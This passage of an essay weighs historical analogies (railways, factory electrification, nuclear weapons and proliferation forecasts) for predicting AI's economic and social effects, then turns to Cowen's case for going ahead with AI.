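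Fogel, who wrote one of the papers, made the best prediction by noticing where the analogy failed. Canals and wagons could do much of what a railroad did, but nothing could replace a rocket, so he expected the space programme's most important results to be knowledge from places that nobody could otherwise reach. He also assumed, less successfully, that rockets would soon have no useful advantage over supersonic airliners for travel on Earth. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to carry passengers for long, stopped flying in 2003.

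Mazlish suggested that spaceflight might do most to change how people see the Earth and space, much as trains had changed how they saw the countryside. Coopersmith thinks the environmental movement confirms this. Dick (2008), in *The Societal Impact of Space Flight*, mentions a writer who links the first Earth Day, in April 1970, to the Apollo missions. The link is plausible, but the movement had other causes, such as Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides.

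Dick, who was NASA's chief historian, says the 1965 authors were confident that the analogy was "suggestive, but not predictive". They had noted that the railroad had its greatest impact in America 50 years after it began. By that measure, space travel should have been transforming society around 2007. FPRI's *The Space Age That Never Arrived* (2007) said that people had done no more in space than the minimum that experts in the 1950s had expected by the 21st century, and far less than enthusiasts had hoped for in the 1960s and 1970s. Robotic missions had been much more successful than human spaceflight. Dick thought the benefits might take longer than the railroad's and could eventually exceed them, but the analogy can't be refuted if it allows for any delay.

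The Academy's project had more influence through another of its books, *Social Indicators* (1966), on how to measure social change as it happens. The book helped start a field of research, and MIT Press was still selling it 40 years later.

### What carries over to AI

The railway booms are good evidence of how investors behave when they finance an expensive network before they know what it will earn. Rival companies build at the same time because each fears being left behind. They may build more capacity than customers will pay for, and those that borrowed can cause their lenders to fail too. The same can happen with data centres, so the analogy meets the main condition for a good one, which is that the old mechanism still operates. It supports the forecast that if AI revenue disappoints while companies are deep in debt, the losses will probably spread well beyond the technology industry.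 Investors are already nervous. Morningstar reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, before their shares partly recovered.

The history of railways can't tell us whether a crash will come, or when. Recovery from overbuilding would also be faster than that history suggests. A surplus railway line could depress its rivals' prices for decades, but a surplus of chips would shrink within a few years as the chips became obsolete, unless companies kept buying more.

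There is much less reason to expect AI to repeat the railroads' long-run social effects. Countries that used very similar trains built different institutions around them. Belgium's government planned and built its main lines from 1834, Britain left construction to private companies that needed Parliament's approval, and the United States gave railroad companies land. In 1872 more than 120 members of the British Parliament sat on railway boards, according to Mazlish. Nobody could have predicted any of this from the engineering alone. AI's social effects may vary even more between countries, because AI can take over decisions as well as physical work.

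A careful forecaster in 1830 could have used Britain's canal mania of the 1790s to warn that investors would build too many railways, but she could not have predicted from the canals that railways would lead to time zones.

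## How far does the electricity analogy help?

American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in 1883, but their factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this delay.

Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judges that AI appears to have all three features. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) raises the concern that economists had applied the label to too many technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser. The label alone predicts little, and forecasters can learn more from the record of how factories adopted electric power.

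### From steam shafts to a motor on every machine

In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, one breakdown could stop the whole factory, and machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, whatever the order of the work.

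The first manufacturers to use electricity for power mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could switch off a department that had no work. Firms typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this cut those costs by less than 1%.

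The large gains came from "unit drive", which put a separate motor on each machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it could require five to seven times as much motor capacity. But without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and skylights, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. By 1901, firms that used electric drive were often reporting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system. An engineer who judged electricity by its fuel savings in 1895 would have badly underestimated its benefits.

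The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The last two columns set 1899 at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year over the first two decades and 5.6% a year over the third. Electric motors already supplied more than half of the power by 1919, so installing them was not enough to speed up that growth.

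### Why the gains came late

The economist Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He and Gavin Wright later gave several reasons for the delay. Most factories still worked, and few owners could profit by scrapping them early. Electricity from regional power companies became cheap only after about 1914. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and Devine thinks such machines were probably not common until after the First World War.

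The gains were broad when they came. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright attribute the gains only partly to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker, and American high schools were producing recruits who could learn new routines quickly.

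British factories adopted electricity later than American ones but used it about as widely by the end of the 1930s, partly because they could copy methods that already worked. Even so, their total factor productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5% in the United States in the 1920s. Knowing when each country would electrify would not have been enough to predict how much it would gain.

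If the analogy holds, AI's main benefits will also come only after other changes, such as new job descriptions, products and laws. The history of steam power gives this some support. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

### The productivity J-curve

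Official statistics may make such delays look longer than they are, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm reorganises around a new technology, statisticians count the hours its staff spend on the work but miss most of the value of what they create, such as better procedures and new skills. Measured productivity therefore stalls or falls at first. Later it grows faster than true productivity, because the firm benefits from work that statisticians did not count as investment.

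A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For four years, ten of them stop making units and redesign the firm's work around AI. Each year one worker spends on the redesign adds 0.3 units to the firm's output in every later year. The last column counts each year's redesign work as worth the ten units those workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Measured output | Output including redesign |
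|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 103 |
| 3 | 96 | 106 |
| 4 | 99 | 109 |
| 5 | 112 | 112 |

In year 4 the firm seems slightly less productive than when it started, but it is actually 9% more productive. Measured output then jumps 13% in year 5, when the real gain is about 3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computers and software and estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

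The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak productivity figures, but it doesn't make those figures a sign of future growth. Measured output in year 1 would have been 90 even if the redesign had been a complete waste of time.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the comparison with a separate, superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

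Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the wider changes in firms and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if its capabilities improve quickly. They also expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI systems. They decline to predict further ahead, arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

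*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, answers common misreadings of the thesis. It says the argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect its support. Even AI that improved itself would face obstacles outside its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide also denies that "normal" means predictable. It calls AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if existing capabilities spread and no new ones are developed. The thesis therefore predicts slow change but is deeply uncertain about what that change will be.

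In a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since accepted growing evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They also stress that their argument about delay does not extend to attackers, who can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They want governments to prepare society for such attacks and avoid drastic restrictions on AI companies.

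Some of their more specific judgements now look wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but by 2026 it equalled or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. They also wrote in the guide that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Neither development refutes their main claim, which is about the obstacles between building a capable system and changing the economy with it.

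### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Electricity needed new power stations and wires, whereas AI reaches people over networks and devices they already have. In 1900, two decades after Thomas Edison patented his light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, cites a survey in which 55% of people in the United States reported using AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

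AI is also improving quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If that continued for four years, a given task would need about 1/81 of the computing power.

AI may even help firms adopt it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and give them free engineering help, because they needed advice to benefit from the motors. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere for much the same reason. But firms may need fewer outside experts for AI, because AI agents can write the software that connects the agents to a firm's records, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory.

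Finally, AI can do research. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. If they are, AI could help invent the products and methods needed to make use of it. With earlier general-purpose technologies, people had to wait for such inventions.

These are strong reasons to expect a shorter delay than electricity's, but they apply to some stages of adoption more than others. Suppose an industry would need 20 years to adopt AI fully, with eight spent on software and training and 12 on replacing equipment, renegotiating contracts and changing laws. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls only to 12.8 years. If AI also halves the second part, the total is 6.8 years. Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is about how much AI can speed up that second part.

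### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data in which about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025. At about the same time, 69% of businesses in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries said they used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Earlier estimates also varied. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys and other estimates in which work-related adoption in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

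None of these figures is comparable with electricity's 25% in 1909, which measured a share of power. A firm can count as an AI user if a few employees consult a chatbot. The share of working hours spent using AI is a closer comparison. *AI as Normal Technology* puts it at only 0.5 to 3.5% in 2024, and it has almost certainly grown since.

Most firms still seem to use AI lightly. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured. The benefits came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Similarly, manufacturers who bought electric motors to save coal found that better production mattered more.

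Even a good tool has little effect on total output if workers seldom use it. If workers used AI for 5% of their hours and got 25% more done in those hours, their overall output per hour would rise by 1.25%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, which economists would struggle to detect.

The national figures are about as unclear as this arithmetic suggests. US output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that most of the gains since late 2022 came from a few industries, whereas the surge of the 1920s was broad. Productivity did grow faster in industries that adopted more AI, but this explains little of the national change. The economist Alex Imas is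 more optimistic. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the national figures were starting to show gains from AI.

So far the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI has become far more capable since they published their essay, but in July the Federal Reserve (2026) still saw "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in output and employment data. However, their critics could also expect little effect while firms are still learning to use AI. Faster growth across most industries within the next few years would be much better evidence for the critics. If AI keeps advancing rapidly for another decade without such growth, that would be good evidence against them.

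### Electricity and military power

Political scientists have used the same analogy to study war. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that theories of military innovation focused on narrow inventions such as aircraft carriers and neglected general-purpose technologies. They study electricity and conclude that such technologies affect armed forces broadly and after a delay, that many of the effects come indirectly through the civilian economy, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain the most.

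Electric power helped armies communicate, but it also let manufacturers produce cheap aluminium for aircraft. An officer in 1890 who understood the pattern could have advised his government to build up its electrical industry and expect uses well beyond any single weapon, but he could not have used it to predict that radar would help defend Britain in 1940, or which countries would be at war.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to transform armed forces in a similar way. Their case study illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because they already knew what effects electricity had had. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about attackers is also a reason to expect exceptions. A small group that uses AI to break into computer networks needs no industrial base of its own and can act long before armies reorganise.

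### How long the delay lasts and what follows it

The electricity analogy holds in the most important respect, because firms still have to reorganise before they benefit fully from a new technology. Forecasters can use it to explain why AI's benefits may be delayed, but not to estimate how long the delay will last.

Electricity's timing was a poor guide to that of computers. David and Wright noted that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electricity had in American factories in 1900. On electricity's timetable, productivity growth should have surged from about 2007, but it rose in about 1995, from roughly 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, and fell back after about 2005. David and Wright warned against this kind of forecast in 1999, because a technology's path depends on decisions that firms and governments have not yet made.

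Current forecasts of growth differ just as much. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), Anthropic's economic scenarios range from 2.4% growth a year to 15.4%. After 15 years, the economy would be 1.4 times its present size at the lower rate and 8.6 times at the higher.

Even a correct forecast of productivity would not be enough to predict the effects on society. Devine's figures show that American factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work. By 1948, after a depression and a world war, they used a third more hours than in 1929. A forecaster could have drawn opposite conclusions about jobs from those two periods. Electricity's effects at home were no easier to foresee. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 55 hours a week on housework in the 1960s,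 slightly more than in the 1920s, despite washing machines and vacuum cleaners that should have saved time.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but that it will affect growth with "long and variable lags". They think it is reasonable to expect growth of 4 to 5% a year for the next 10 to 15 years, and consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely. They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

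## How far does the nuclear weapons analogy help?

Writers who worry about catastrophe tend to compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than electricity. The comparison is useful for studying long-range forecasts because many people wrote down what they expected from the bomb, and more than 80 years have passed since. When the first nuclear explosion took place in 1945, some scientists had already foreseen part of how the bomb would change the world. *The Next 50 Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, 2019) therefore overstates the case when it says that witnesses to the explosion knew the world had changed but "could not have foretold how".

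### What physics allowed people to foresee

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told a British audience that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a single reaction would set off two more, then four, then eight. Eighty doublings would reach about 10²⁴ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in about a millionth of a second. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

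Szilard was right in 1933 about the principle of a nuclear chain reaction, but he didn't know which element would work. By December 1938 his experiments had gone so badly that he suggested withdrawing his patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found signs that neutrons could split uranium atoms.

Leading physicists still had doubts. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. Niels Bohr worked out that a bomb would need a rare form of uranium and thought separating enough of it would take the industrial effort of a whole country. Bohr's physics was sound, but he underestimated what a government at war would pay for. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Whether the bomb would exist by 1945 therefore depended partly on human choices.

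The scale of the explosion was easier to foresee than the date, because physicists could calculate how much energy a splitting atom releases. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), in which they expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence". Their colleagues in New Mexico exploded one of about that size five weeks later. The Chicago scientists also didn't mention the hydrogen bomb, and the first one, in 1952, was about 500 times as powerful as the bomb they expected.

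### How the social predictions turned out

The Chicago scientists' best predictions were about politics. Franck and colleagues wrote that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. They argued that secrecy would not prevent it, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and that buying up uranium would not either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find its own. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

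American intelligence agencies did worse on the same question. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of six decades of nuclear forecasts, reports that in 1948 the agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. They repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test.

Franck and colleagues were less accurate about what would follow. They thought a rival might catch up in eight to ten years, but the Soviet Union did not have as many warheads as the United States until the late 1970s. They also thought the arms race was likely to lead to war. If no agreement was possible, the only protection they could suggest was to scatter America's cities and industries across the country, which no government seriously tried.

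In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, as the political scientist John Mueller recalls in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. None did, apart from tests. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. Read as a 100% forecast, Snow's claim gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. He was right that small risks add up, but even a 99% chance within ten years requires an annual risk of about 37%.

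Snow had reported a much better forecast. In The Spectator in 1954, he recalled that scientists after Hiroshima had assumed both halves of the world would own large numbers of bombs within about fifteen years. This came true, although Snow wrote his account of their expectations after the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

The best-known forecast of how nuclear weapons would spread is President John F. Kennedy's. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The table lists his forecast with others from Yusuf's history. It counts Israel as a nuclear power, although Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and counts India from its first test, which India called peaceful.

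| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1960 | Chinese test between 1962 and 1964 | 1964 |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers possible within a decade | Two, China and Israel |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Without a test ban, perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | A partial ban, then about six in 1970 and seven in 1975 |
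| US intelligence, 1966 | Indian test in 1967 | 1974 |
| Leonard Beaton, British defence analyst, 1966 | As many as 32 nuclear states by 1995 | About eight |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build a bomb | Two of the ten did, Pakistan and South Africa |

South Africa later dismantled its bombs. In 2026, nine states have an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Yusuf calculates that at least 19 countries would have the bomb if every country that forecasters had at some point considered a leading suspect had built one. The forecasters' lists included every future nuclear power, but also many countries that never built a bomb.

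Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters mistook the ability to build a bomb for the intention to do so. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to build atomic weapons had done so. Only four countries had, and Healey was probably already wrong, because by Beaton's later estimate Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to. McNamara's memorandum rated the motives of most of his eight countries as low or unclear, but Kennedy left out the distinction between ability and motive when he spoke to the press a month later.

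Shocks also distorted the forecasts. In 1966 American intelligence judged that only India could build a bomb in the next several years. After India's test, the CIA listed ten such countries. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that limited which futures and policies they considered. If so, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did much better from 1988 onwards, perhaps because by then many countries that could build a bomb had chosen not to.

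The record could still change. The American think tank CNAS (2026) studies South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential nuclear powers. Sweden, one of Yusuf's clearest examples of a false alarm, has no bomb of its own, but it has drastically changed its nuclear policy since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to DW (2026).

### Did the warnings help to defeat themselves?

Some of these forecasts may have failed because governments acted on them. Kennedy made his forecast to explain why he kept negotiating a test ban. Five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. Yusuf describes Kennedy's statement as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but the transcript shows that he was giving possible totals, including existing nuclear states, if the negotiations failed. Because the negotiations partly succeeded,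 nobody can tell how accurate the forecast would have been without a treaty.

The larger response was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the existing nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Yusuf thinks that Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, may have emphasised arms control because intelligence agencies had repeatedly told them it could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

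Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. We would expect this pattern if the treaty restrained its members, but also if it restrained nobody and the countries that wanted a bomb stayed out or left.

The timing is some evidence that the treaty doesn't deserve all the credit. In 1962 Beaton and his co-author John Maddox could already name Canada, India, Israel and Sweden as countries that were able to build a bomb but had so far chosen not to. They were wrong about what India and Israel would do later, but Canada and Sweden had turned away from the bomb before the NPT existed.

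Mueller argues that nuclear weapons spread slowly because they are expensive, provoke other countries and have little military use. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a summary of his book, credits the weapons' high cost and low usefulness at least as much as efforts to stop the spread. Yusuf puts more weight on American promises to defend allies, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own bomb. American pressure also helped to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. A lack of interest in the bomb does not easily explain those two cases.

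Luck may explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Mueller thinks that people have either been extraordinarily lucky or have exaggerated the danger. We can't tell which from the record, and avoiding nuclear war needn't have taken unusual luck. If the risk was 1% each year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war was about 44%. Heisbourg, in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be*, warns that the absence of nuclear war has made the past spread of these weapons look more benign than it was.

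Warnings also made some things worse. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. Yusuf argues that inflated estimates of Soviet forces encouraged arms control but also gave the United States a reason to build far more weapons than it needed. In 2003 fear of a nuclear-armed Iraq helped justify a war, although Iraq had shut down its weapons programmes years earlier.

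Which of these explanations is correct matters for AI. If treaties and security guarantees limited the spread of nuclear weapons, similar measures might limit the spread of dangerous AI. But if most countries simply had little use for the bomb, the nuclear record gives much less reason for hope, because companies and governments have many uses for AI.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Researchers have tried to draw many lessons for AI from nuclear history. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases, the web and reference lists for English-language work that explicitly used the nuclear case to learn about the risks of AI or how to govern it. She selected 43 works, leaving out those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing agreements to cover military uses of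 AI.

She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** How people tried to control a powerful technology before and soon after it arrived. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had penetrated even the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers can't count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work at the last minute.
- **International security.** How rival states compete and avoid war. One model of a technology race suggests that safety research can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
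- **International institutions.** Whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Most of the analyses stress that inspectors would find software much harder to monitor than uranium.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** What AI regulators can learn from nuclear power, including rules that make a developer show that its risks are below a set limit.

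According to these works, AI is comparable to nuclear weapons because both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause global harm. The works also describe large differences: AI is software, it advances faster, private companies lead its development, and there is nothing like the agreement about its risks that followed Hiroshima.

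Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. It offers concepts such as deterrence, examples of what to avoid, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious plans. Discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI can also be useful. Her argument is persuasive for exploring policies and giving warnings, which don't require a strong analogy. But the papers she selected probably favour her conclusion, since researchers who think the analogy is useless have little reason to write a paper drawing lessons from it. Her argument also doesn't show that the nuclear case can be used to predict AI's effect on society, which would require the same causes to be at work.

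### Lessons from the failed Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons began in June 1946, when the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first, and negotiations failed.

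One lesson is that rivals will probably reject a plan that preserves the leader's advantage. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They think the NPT succeeded later because both superpowers had become vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on strict limits for AI until both believe they would benefit.

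Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, American domestic politics and too much secrecy. They argue that secrecy damaged both the quality of the government's discussions and the trust an agreement required. But they see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders took seriously ideas that would normally seem naive. Supporters of ambitious AI agreements might therefore want to have plans ready before a crisis.

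Franck and colleagues had warned that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed for such an agreement. The plan's failure fits their warning but doesn't confirm it, because the Soviet Union had started its own bomb programme during the war and might have rejected international control whatever the Americans did.

### Deterrence applied to AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a version of nuclear deterrence for AI, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from trying to dominate the world by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing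 its data centres.

A serious objection to MAIM is that rivals would have to act before they could be sure of the danger. A country whose submarines would survive a nuclear attack can wait until bombs have exploded before it retaliates. Under MAIM, a state that waited could lose its chance to act. Suppose that in 2% of years a rival is close to superintelligence, that spies detect this 90% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of their alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no such threat.

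Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide good information and want states to agree on more transparency, and both would help. However, even the full-time forecasters of the AI Futures Project were surprised in November 2026 by how much AI was speeding up research at one company.

The nuclear half of the analogy is also uncertain, because scholars disagree about whether deterrence kept the peace. Winston Churchill predicted in 1955 that mutual terror would bring safety, and many strategists think it did. Mueller argues that the memory of two world wars was enough to deter another, and that Soviet leaders never seriously considered attacking Western Europe. If he is right, the absence of a third world war is poor evidence that nuclear deterrence works.

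### Differences that matter for forecasting

Nuclear weapons have essentially one purpose, so predictions about them are relatively easy to state and check, such as how many countries will have them and whether anyone will use one. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a forecaster has to choose among thousands of effects. A country could also give up nuclear weapons and keep a modern economy, but giving up AI would do it much more economic harm. The restraint most countries showed over nuclear weapons is therefore a poor basis for predicting how AI will spread.

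Governments controlled the bomb from the start, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, claimed that only a wealthy state would concentrate as much money as the Manhattan Project did, about $30 billion adjusted for inflation. That was wrong, because the largest technology companies now invest far more than that each year, much of it in AI. But the paper was right that companies respond to different incentives from governments. A forecaster therefore has to predict how customers, investors and competitors will act, as well as presidents and generals.

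Bomb-makers also need scarce material. The official rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, so analysts can estimate the maximum number of bombs a country could make from its stocks. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, because few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. A forecast that assumes a few countries will keep control of AI could fail after a single leak.

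The first nuclear test proved that the bomb worked, and Hiroshima showed everyone what it could do. Martin and Halina point out that researchers don't agree on how they would recognise artificial general intelligence. AI's capabilities arrive gradually and unevenly, so there may be no moment when governments accept the same evidence and respond together. A forecaster who expects an AI treaty to follow a shock like Hiroshima is assuming that such a shock will come.

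Nuclear history is therefore more useful for identifying choices and likely mistakes than for predicting outcomes. A government can use it to ask who should control scarce inputs, what to offer countries that hold back, and whether it is confusing a rival's abilities with its intentions. In 1945 Franck and colleagues knew several of the options, including rationing uranium and inspecting how countries used it, but they couldn't predict which ones governments would choose. They also didn't mention promises to defend allies, which may have done as much as any treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

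## What can still be said if the long run cannot be forecast?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone can forecast its long-run effects. Cowen thinks nobody can and concludes that the United States should go ahead with AI, while others see the same ignorance as a reason to stop.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that almost all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change. He says that AI will bring such change and that American dominance is under strain.

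Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology imperfectly and its later effects hardly at all. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what the printing press would bring. It helped make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests it had a part in Europe's wars of religion. He would still choose to have the press "in a heartbeat".

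Cowen therefore recommends radical agnosticism, which treats every specific scenario for AI as fairly unlikely. He regards human extinction as one distant possibility among many. In his view, people who think hard about AI tend to become pessimistic because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how a transformed one would hold together, so the longer people argue, the more convincing destruction seems. He doesn't dismiss safety work, and has funded some research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

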